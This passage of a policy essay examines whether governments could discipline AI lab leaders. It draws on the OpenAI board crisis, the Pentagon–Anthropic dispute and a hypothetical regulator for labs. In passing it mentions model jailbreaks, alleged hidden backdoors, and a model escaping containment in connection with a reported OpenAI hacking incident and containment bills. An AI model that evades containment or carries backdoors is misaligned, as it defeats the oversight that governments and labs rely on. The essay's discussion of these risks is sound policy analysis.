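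The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out other motives. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic when the export controls arrived. It warns that a president could use the same informal power to favour a company his family had invested in, or to demand political changes to a model's answers. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but with public disclosure and court review.

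### Whether any of this reaches the choice of managers

Neither the accord nor the export controls give the federal government power over who runs a lab. The controls give it power over decisions, because they affect a company's products. They aren't supervisory leverage in the strict sense, because they directly penalize the company and not its managers personally. A chief executive may lose his job if his company's best model is off the market, but the board would make that decision, and it might blame the government instead.

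The conditions on OpenAI come closer to Party control. The attorneys general didn't choose any directors, but they secured a commitment about who would. Investors who wanted to take over the foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's board would have to deal with two state governments as well as the foundation.

Classified work could also give officials power over a lab's leaders. OpenAI has a contract to supply AI on the Defense Department's classified systems. If a lab needed its own security clearance for such work, officials could in principle make it replace its chief executive to keep the contract, as they can with other defence contractors. But the lab could instead give up the work or place it in a subsidiary with its own cleared head. Clearances are also meant to protect secrets, and a manager who can be trusted with secrets may still make reckless decisions about releases.

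### What a public shareholding would add

Two proposals from 2026 would make the American public a part-owner of AI companies. Altman has suggested giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI through a national investment fund, which could pay returns directly to Americans. VandeHei and Allen describe the plan as preliminary and likely to need approval from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the industry, from AI developers to chipmakers. Its goal is to make annual payments to every American, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026).

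An ordinary 5% stake would give the government almost no control over safety. The foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so the government's shares wouldn't elect any. Officials might get more information, and they could complain at shareholders' meetings. But the government obtained the limited launch of GPT-5.6 without owning any shares, so it's hard to see what the stake would add.

A government stake in OpenAI would bring more control if it came with special rights. A golden share, like the one in U.S. Steel, could carry a veto over the release of certain models. The veto would come from the terms of the share, so it would be equally strong whether the government owned 5% of the company or 0.001%.

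Owning half of a lab would not always let the government dominate its board, as it normally would at other companies. If the government held half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have about 25% of the general vote. Even with all of those shares it would have 49.9%, and the founders could still outvote it whenever four of them agreed. The trust would still choose four of Anthropic's directors, and the foundation would still choose all of OpenAI's. To control either company, the government would need a law that changed these voting rights as well as one that gave it shares.

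The bill could make more difference at Meta and Alphabet. Their founders hold voting majorities because their shares carry ten votes each, and a very large issue of new voting shares could reduce or end those majorities. The government might then be able to elect directors, who could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model.

The government would also own half of several competing labs. A common owner has less reason to want one lab to rush out a model ahead of another, since it would profit from both. It could ask all of them to wait, much as SASAC can move managers among the companies it owns. But it would be paying every American out of the labs' profits, so a long pause would cost voters money.

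## Why lab leaders differ from Party-appointed managers

Premise 4 assumes that a lab's chief executive would make safer decisions to keep his job, as the head of a state oil company might. But the head of the oil company depends on the Party for nearly everything he could do next, while a lab's founder has a fortune and other people who would hire or fund him.

### What each manager has to lose

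A manager who thinks only of his own interests will avoid a risky decision if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the decision leads to a sanction, *C* is what the sanction would cost him, and *G* is what he gains from the decision. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

The general manager of a state chemicals company can earn a bonus of 300,000 yuan by skipping a safety test and opening a plant two months early. He earns 900,000 yuan a year and expects to work for another ten years. If the Party dismisses him, he will get no other senior job and will live on 100,000 yuan a year, so dismissal would cost him 8 million yuan. He will run the test if he thinks skipping it carries more than a 3.75% chance of dismissal.

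A hypothetical founder of an AI lab owns $10 billion of its shares. If he released a model before his staff finished testing it, the lab would beat a rival to market and his shares would gain 1%, or $100 million. If a regulator then made the lab dismiss him, he would keep the shares and could start another lab with investors' money. He would pay $200 million to avoid the disruption and embarrassment of dismissal, so he would wait for the tests only if the chance of being dismissed for an early release were above 50%.

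| Manager and sanction | Gain from the risk | Cost of the sanction | Chance needed to deter | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Decision at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State manager, dismissal | 0.3 million yuan | 8 million yuan | 3.75% | 0.8 million yuan | Runs the test |
| Founder, dismissal | $100 million | $200 million | 50% | $20 million | Releases the model |
| Founder, bar from all AI labs | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% | $200 million | Waits |

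The third row contains the best reply to the objection. Dismissal is a weak threat to a founder because he could run another lab, but a regulator could bar him from running any lab, as American regulators can bar a banker from every insured bank. Although he would still be rich, he could no longer do the work he chose.

The reply depends heavily on the $2 billion figure, which is a guess about how much the founder cares about building AI. A founder who mainly wanted money would lose much less, since he could keep his shares and invest elsewhere. One who planned to retire next year would lose almost nothing. But a founder with $10 billion may not care much about another $100 million, which would make him easier to deter than the table implies.

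The 10% chance could be the product of a 50% chance that the regulator discovers the founder skipped the tests, a 40% chance that it can then prove it, and a 50% chance that it then dares to act. If the chance of proof were only 10%, the overall chance would fall to 2.5%, too low to deter the founder or even the state manager. British and American bank regulators have had the most trouble with proving violations and acting on them, so a harsher penalty alone may not achieve much.

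Some lab leaders, such as Google's chief executive, were hired and are not founders. They have a smaller stake and fewer votes than founders do, so they have more to fear from dismissal. They can still move to another company, though, which the head of a core state firm can almost never do.

The condition also leaves out the founder's convictions. A founder who believes that a less careful rival will build the same model next month may think that releasing his own first makes the world safer. The release is then worth much more to him than the increase in the value of his shares, and he might accept being barred from the industry to go ahead with it.

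### How OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

A sanction deters a chief executive only if he expects it to last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to rehire him four days later.

The board then had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

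Much of the evidence about the dismissal became public in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, Reuters reports. He said Altman had set executives against one another, and that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman. Toner told the court that the board's decision began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

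Sutskever put his case to the board in a 52-page memo. According to a repost of The Verge's report, Murati had given him screenshots and records of text messages, and Toner testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight and manipulated its procedures. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the document removing Altman.

The board gave a much shorter explanation in public the next day. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it no longer had confidence in him (O'Brien, 2023). It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

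The board made Murati interim chief executive. She privately supported its decision to remove Altman but was also talking to him about his return, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. When he asked her by text whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

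By then the directors were losing control of the company. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, openly backed Altman through its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them there.

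If most of the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run it. The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for a new board. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the firm found that the old directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns. The new directors expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board in March 2024.

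The sworn testimony from 2026 is more critical of Altman than the summary. Some of the witnesses had helped remove him and had reason to defend that decision, while the summary comes from a company that had already rehired him. In both accounts, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him.

That power wasn't enough, because the directors couldn't order anyone to stay. Their decision depended on the cooperation of hundreds of engineers and a large investor, who could all take their work or money elsewhere. The head of a Chinese state firm has no such protection. When the Party replaced the chairman of China Resources, his managers learned of it at a meeting, and no rival company was ready to hire them all.

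The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive over a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The directors also gave the staff very little reason to support them. If they had published evidence that Altman was about to release something dangerous, some of the 750 might not have signed.

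A regulator would also be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were, because employees can pressure board members into resigning but can't replace a public authority. Barring Altman from the whole industry would have weakened the employees' 2023 threat to leave for Microsoft. They could still have moved there, but Microsoft couldn't have put him in charge of an AI department, so they couldn't have worked for him.

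Staff and investors could still fight back in other ways, such as by lobbying the politicians who set the regulator's budget or warning that the company would collapse. A government that used the lab's models, or counted on it to stay ahead of China, might well give in. The founder could also move to a country that didn't recognise the bar and take his best engineers with him. China restricts foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers, but few democracies would do that to stop a founder from starting a new lab.

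### A government that wanted fewer limits

A power that employees and investors can't overturn is also more dangerous if its holder wants the wrong thing. The Party uses its power over managers for its own purposes, which may or may not include safety. Premise 5 assumes that whoever held a similar power over AI labs would use it to make them safer.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute in detail.

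American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but insisted on keeping two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

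On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was contradicting himself by threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

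Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March and was the first publicly given to an American company, according to CTV News.

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military may do within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

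Officials also worried about reliability in combat. They cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. The Pentagon took this as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

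Anthropic's argument was partly technical, since it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also argued that a limit to "lawful" uses was too weak because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't anticipate. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. He had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

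The courts have so far disagreed about the case. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from someone else.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law was aimed at deliberate deception, and warned that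 Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whoever is right about the weapons, the government used its power over a lab to get safety limits removed. Pentagon officials would dispute that description, because they believed the limits could get soldiers killed. But if officials and a lab can disagree this much about which choice is safer, giving officials power over the lab's managers won't reliably produce the choices that people worried about AI risk would want.

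Less than four months later, the same government pressed Anthropic in the other direction with the export order of June 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company suspended its Fable and Mythos models for everyone to avoid trouble in complying. Officials cited national security both in February, when they demanded fewer limits, and in June, when they demanded more.

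The dispute is also evidence of how lab leaders respond to pressure. Anthropic declared that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It kept the two limits, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A Party-appointed chairman would be very unlikely to answer a minister this way.

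But the government threatened the company, not Amodei personally. Officials can threaten the personal clearance of the head of any contractor with a Top Secret facility clearance, which Anthropic had, but nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that they threatened Amodei's. If they had been able to bar him from the industry, they could have told the board to replace him with someone more agreeable. The founders might have chosen a successor who shared his views, but that person would have known that the government could bar them too.

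Defenders of an outside power can reply that a law could restrict it to safety and let managers appeal to a court, whereas the Party's power has no such limits. The courts gave Anthropic some protection, but Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the ban, and the appeals court let the Pentagon's other designation stand. A chief executive reinstated after six months might find that his successor had already released the model or removed the limits.

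### Whether officials could judge a lab's decisions

Officials who sincerely wanted safety would also have to be able to recognise it. The Party has an advantage because some of its senior officials, such as the former car executive Miao Wei, come from the industries they oversee. Other governments have far fewer officials who have trained a frontier model.

The Pentagon's case against Claude isn't encouraging. Its technical argument was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, a senior official, warned that Anthropic could disable or change the model during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company added new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors.

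The district court found that nobody had explained how any of this would work. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that an installed model doesn't change by itself. The government didn't rebut this evidence. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model and replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

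The appeals court worried more about later versions of the model. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority thought the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old one forever. This concern is compatible with Judge Lin's findings, because a company may be unable to sabotage a model it has delivered but still able to decide how the next one will behave, and tests may not reveal all of those decisions.

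Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. If nobody can fully predict what a model will do, the lab will struggle to prove that releasing it was safe, and any safety regulator will struggle to prove that it was reckless. The outcome of a dispute would then depend largely on who had the burden of proof.

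In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about a supposed "jailbreak" in the new models, meaning a way of getting them to ignore their restrictions. The government's order may have been right, but RUSI reports that it came before the two sides began working on a way to assess how serious such flaws are.

Governments can hire or borrow people who know more. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and bring in independent experts. RUSI prefers this to the American approach because the EU's powers are in a published law, while the US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it wants to see before release. But labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and there is no agreement on how much access outside testers need.

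Someone who supervises managers also doesn't need to understand everything their engineers do. A British bank regulator can ask whether a manager took reasonable steps without having the expertise to redesign the bank's computer system. A regulator could ask whether a lab's chief executive finished the tests he had promised, read the results, or overruled his own safety staff, and a competent investigator can find the answers in emails and minutes. It would be harder to judge a chief executive who followed every procedure when the tests themselves were badly designed.

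The regulator would need specialists to judge the tests, and many of the best ones work at the labs or may want to work there later. They would bring knowledge, but also ties to former colleagues and possible future employers. The Chinese companies with former officials among their executives seem to have escaped safety inspections through similar ties.

### Political control and private control

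Free-market critics think governments shouldn't have this sort of power even if they hire better experts. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes government ownership of AI companies as well as milder arrangements, such as public shareholdings and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition. Once officials have a stake in AI companies, he says, they have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, which harms innovation and free speech.

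Thierer mainly objects to government ownership, and he would accept broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. A power to bar reckless managers could be one such regulation. But his worry still applies if officials have wide discretion over its use. A chief executive who needs their approval may start building what those officials want, much as Chinese labs have adapted to Beijing's wishes without waiting for orders.

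In the Anthropic dispute, free-market groups defended a company's right to keep its safety limits. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation told the appeals court that the Pentagon would destabilise markets by imposing conditions beyond its own contracts (TPAF 2026). Court records in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* show that technology trade associations, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. People who want strict limits on AI and people who want little government can therefore oppose the same official.

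But competition gives labs little reason to protect people who aren't their customers. A business that dislikes Claude can switch to a rival's model. If someone uses a model to attack the grid and a hospital loses power, the hospital may have no business to withdraw, because it never bought anything from the lab.

Private control is also hard for the public to check. Hegseth complained that Anthropic's "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. Anthropic denied wanting one, and Hegseth was defending his own power, but nobody had elected the executives. The public also had no say in 2023, when a few directors, a large investor and several hundred employees settled who would run OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they don't have to publish much.

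Governments keep secrets too, as the classified threshold shows, but Anthropic could sue the government, see the memo behind its designation and get a public ruling on whether the memo made sense. Someone who thinks a lab is about to release a dangerous model usually has no right to see the test results and no similar way to challenge the release beforehand.

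## A limited power over lab leaders, tested on hard cases

A government could take far less power over lab leaders than the Party has over the heads of state firms. It could let a regulator reject or remove a few named managers for safety reasons and leave every other choice to the company. No government has proposed exactly this. This section sketches such a scheme to test the idea, not to recommend it.

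### The parts of the scheme

Suppose Congress creates a regulator for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI. Its powers have five parts, and bank regulators already use something close to four of them.

| Part | What the law would require | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Covered posts | Chief executive, board chair, head of research, head of safety | British list of senior bankers, much shortened |
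| Approval | The board picks a candidate, and the regulator has 30 days to refuse on stated grounds | British prior approval |
| Written responsibilities | The lab names one person for each kind of safety decision, including internal use | British statement of responsibilities |
| Report of an overruling | The lab tells the regulator within 72 hours when anyone overrules the head of safety | None |
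| Removal or industry bar | The regulator must prove a serious failure to take reasonable steps, at a hearing, with appeal to a federal court | American bank removal, with a test closer to Britain's |

The grounds for refusal would be dishonesty, incompetence or a record of breaking safety commitments. A candidate's opinions about AI wouldn't count.

The 72-hour limit comes from a bill that would regulate the labs differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make the largest labs hire licensed private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees in July. If Congress doesn't pass it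 before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The head of safety would also need protection from being fired for objecting. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the later bill lists no such section.

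The scheme leaves out the parts of the Chinese system that a democracy would find hardest to accept. The regulator couldn't choose candidates, promote managers or rotate them between labs, whose shareholders are rivals, and it would have nothing like Party discipline. It could punish managers, but it wouldn't have the control over their whole careers that makes the Organization Department so hard for them to ignore.

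### A release over the safety head's objection

In one hypothetical case, tests show that a new model can help an amateur break into hospital networks. The head of safety objects in writing on Monday. On Tuesday the chief executive decides that the safeguards are good enough and releases the model. The lab has until Friday to report that he overruled her.

By Friday the model has been public for three days. The lab can still withdraw it if customers use it through the lab's own servers, but not if the lab has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

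The regulator starts with good evidence: the test results, the objection and the chief executive's reasons for rejecting it. If the law copied American banking rules, the regulator could suspend him at once. But the model would stay online unless his stand-in chose to withdraw it. A full case would take much longer. British regulators took five years to fine TSB's former chief information officer for the botched launch of a computer system.

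Power over managers alone therefore can't stop this release. It works only if fear of punishment deters the chief executive beforehand. The duty to report helps because he can no longer hope that the regulator won't find out. In the earlier example, a founder stood to gain $100 million from releasing a model early and faced a 10% chance of punishment, partly because the regulator had only a 50% chance of discovering the release. Certain discovery would raise the chance of punishment to 20%. If the founder considered being barred from the industry as bad as losing $700 million, he would release the model early at a 10% chance of punishment but wait at 20%.

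The law could also require the report at least a week before the release. This would give someone time to act, but the waiting period is a power over the release decision rather than over the manager.

The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a more developed power of this kind, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect immediately, even without a full technical assessment, and would lapse after 45 days at most. The lab would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order at the hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

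An order like this could take the hospital-hacking model offline on the day the report arrived. But the lab could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so the government could stop a model for up to 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence.

The duty to report could also change how people behave inside the lab. A cautious head of safety might object to everything so nobody could blame her later. One who wanted to stay on good terms with her boss might never put an objection in writing. The regulator would find it hard to interpret a year without reports, just as it is hard to know why British banks report so few of their senior managers.

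Overruling her also can't count as misconduct in itself, because that would put her in charge of the lab. The regulator would have to show, for instance, that the chief executive never read the results or broke the lab's published safety rules. If he read everything and made a bad judgement in good faith, he would probably keep his job.

### A dangerous model kept for internal use

In the next case, a lab trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and decides not to sell it. Its researchers use the model to write code for its successor. The head of safety does not object, so there is no overruling to report.

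The regulator could learn about the model from an employee, an auditor or the lab's own reports. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to unredacted records at any time and require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. But it counts a company as "large" only if it has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years, as well as $1 billion in AI spending. The auditing duty begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A lab funded by wealthy investors, with no product to sell, would escape both duties, although the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

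This gap matters because a lab that keeps its models for internal use may have little revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, mentions the start-up SSI, which the author had last heard was worth $32 billion and had about 320 words on its website. Such a lab would find it harder to stay below a threshold based only on spending.

A model could easily do harm before anyone outside the lab knew it existed, if someone stole it or it broke out of the systems meant to contain it. In July 2026, a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led members of Congress to take this risk more seriously. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the bill. Another House bill would let the government shut down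 or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

An emergency order might also come too late to cover the successor. An order under the FRONTIER Act would automatically extend to models that a lab develops from a restricted model's outputs after the order, but it would cover a successor the lab had already finished only if it named that model.

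The written responsibilities are the most useful part of the scheme in this case. Someone at the lab must sign for the model's internal use, and the regulator can ask her which tests she saw and who had access. Without a signature, a lab could truthfully say that hundreds of researchers had gradually started using the model without anyone deciding that they should. But the regulator can ask only after it learns that the model exists, which might take months.

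### A barred founder who keeps his votes

Suppose the regulator proves its case against a founder and bars him from running any AI lab. He still owns his shares and uses them to elect a loyal board. The board hires his former deputy, and he calls her every evening with instructions.

American banking law would stop the first of these moves, because a barred banker can't vote for a bank's directors. The same rule at a lab would take effect with the order, and the company's share register would provide the evidence. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 61% of the votes. If he couldn't vote, the remaining 39% would decide, and a group with 20% of all the votes could take control, possibly without the regulator ever having examined it.

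The law could instead transfer his votes to independent people approved by the government, like the proxy holders at foreign-owned defence contractors. But government-approved people would then choose the board of a private American company, which would bring the scheme much closer to what the Party does.

The telephone calls are harder to stop. British company law uses the term "shadow director" for someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. A similar rule would let the regulator act against the founder, and also against the deputy for obeying him. The regulator would need emails, phone records or a witness, and the investigation could take a year, during which the founder would in effect still be running the lab. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers and require them to disclose who ultimately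 owns them. This would show who holds the votes, but not whose instructions the chief executive follows.

The bill is tougher in one respect, because anyone who wilfully directs a violation of an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, whether or not they hold a post at the lab. This would give a barred founder good reason to be careful about a model already under such an order, but not about any other model.

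None of these rules would help if the deputy agreed with him. She might release the same model for the same reasons without a single call, and the regulator couldn't reject her for her opinions.

### A government that wants the release

In the last case, the danger comes from the government. Officials want a lab to hand over a model without some of its safeguards, and the chief executive refuses because he thinks that would be unsafe. The officials could then pressure him by using a regulator's power to end his career.

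The scheme could include a one-way rule that lets the regulator punish a manager for going ahead with something dangerous but never for holding back. That would block the most direct threat, but the regulator could still put pressure on a manager by reopening an old complaint about sloppy testing or delaying the lab's next appointment.

The chief executive or the board would have to prove the real motive in court. The Pentagon made its threats to Anthropic fairly openly, and even then the company waited about six months for Judge Lin's ruling. A more careful official would leave less evidence, and if the chief executive were dismissed, a successor could remove the safeguards before any judge ruled.

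Letting a manager stay in his post until the appeal is over would reduce this risk, but it would also keep the reckless chief executive in the hospital-hacking case in charge. One answer is to let the regulator pause a model's release within a day but remove a manager only after he has lost in court. Removal would be slower because a mistaken one could hand the company to whoever pleases the government, while a lab would lose some weeks of business from a mistaken pause.

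Even this protects the lab only from the regulator. The president could still cancel contracts or threaten to use the Defense Production Act, which gives him wide powers over industry for national defence. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, but it would not similarly limit officials who want fewer restrictions.

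Keeping the regulator independent would also be difficult. Under the bill, the commerce secretary, who works for the president, makes the final decision and doesn't need the agreement of the new AI security official. Congress could create a separate agency, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that the president must be able to dismiss the head of an agency run by one person. If the president wanted the release, he might be able to replace the regulator as well as frighten the lab.

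This is the scheme's worst result and the most damaging to premise 5. The limits on the power make it harder to misuse, but they can't make its holder care about safety.

### What American law would allow

A president couldn't set up the scheme by executive order. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that a robust licensing system for frontier AI would almost certainly need a new statute. The most promising existing powers would achieve only parts of it. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions, but LawAI calls this unprecedentedly aggressive. Export controls can restrict a closed model but generally don't cover software that a company has made public. Both laws deal mainly with goods, information and production, and wouldn't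 give officials a general say over who runs a lab.

**Due process.** The Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's livelihood, though a hearing can sometimes come afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court let a regulator suspend a bank president without a prior hearing because the law entitled him to a prompt one afterwards. A grand jury had already indicted that banker, so a chief executive who had only overruled his head of safety would have a stronger claim to be heard first. Large fines would raise another problem, because the court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when an agency seeks a financial penalty. A scheme that relied on removing executives rather than fining them would have a better chance of keeping its hearings inside the agency, though lawyers would certainly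 challenge this.

A founder barred from a job keeps his shares, so he would struggle to claim compensation for lost property. He would have a stronger claim if the government took away his shares' voting rights. The government could answer that he still keeps all the profits from his shares and that banking law has long had such a rule. He could reply that bankers accept the rule when they apply for a licence and insured deposits, whereas he built his company without asking the government for either.

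Labs would argue on free speech grounds that a model is a form of expression and that releasing one is like publishing a book. American courts have given computer code some constitutional protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code can count as speech. The government can't require approval of a newspaper's editor, but it would have much more freedom if courts treated a lab like a bank or a chemical plant.

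*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) shows how close a ban on working in a business can come to a restriction on speech. Regulators revoked an investment adviser's registration after his criminal convictions and then tried to stop him from publishing newsletters. The Supreme Court let him publish. The majority relied on the wording of the statute, but three justices would have relied on free speech. A bar on managing a company that trains models would be easier to defend than one that also stopped the founder from writing and sharing code on his own.

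State governments could act without waiting for Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to. Illinois had recently passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One New York State Senate bill puts the rules for frontier developers under an office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff would be more familiar with approving managers than most AI regulators would be. Another New York State Senate bill deals with outside verification of whether labs follow their own safety frameworks.

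States also write company law, and Delaware used its position as OpenAI's state of incorporation in the company's restructuring. But a lab that disliked a state's rules on directors could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas.

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this route. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The ban would very likely cover a state duty to report when a safety head is overruled. State approval of a chief executive might survive, since the bill doesn't mention the choice of managers, but labs would argue that such approval was really a condition for releasing models.

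### Buying the controlling shares

A government that found all this too weak could try to become the owner. The Constitution lets it take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or 51% for $102 million, and control the company either way.

Anthropic might be far cheaper in proportion to its size, because the special shares held by its trust and its founders carry control but no claim on profits. Porcaro argues that if the government took only those two shares, it would effectively control a company that was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation, and might pay only a small fraction of that.

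The price wouldn't be zero, because control has value. But courts usually measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and the trust can't profit from its share. The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, and Anthropic had warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

Porcaro calls the approach novel and expects lawsuits. Congress would probably have to authorise it, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills on his own authority in 1952. If the government took the share from Founder LLC, the 90-day rule that ends the founders' voting power might also limit the government's control of 50.1% of the votes to three months, unless the statute overrode the charter.

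The method would work less well at Meta and Alphabet. The founders' extra votes there come from shares with full economic value, and those shares generally become ordinary one-vote shares when an outsider acquires them.

As the owner, the government could dismiss the chief executive in the hospital-hacking case within hours and order his successor to withdraw the model. At Anthropic, it would not have to worry about a barred founder, because it would hold the votes itself. But ownership would strengthen the government's power in every case, including a dispute over safeguards, where the government is the danger and nobody at the top of the lab could refuse it for long. The engineers could still leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and Porcaro lists this among the likely complications.

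### Rules for the company, the auditors or the model

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI would set rules for the whole company, require audits, or require approval of each model, but would not give the government power over managers.

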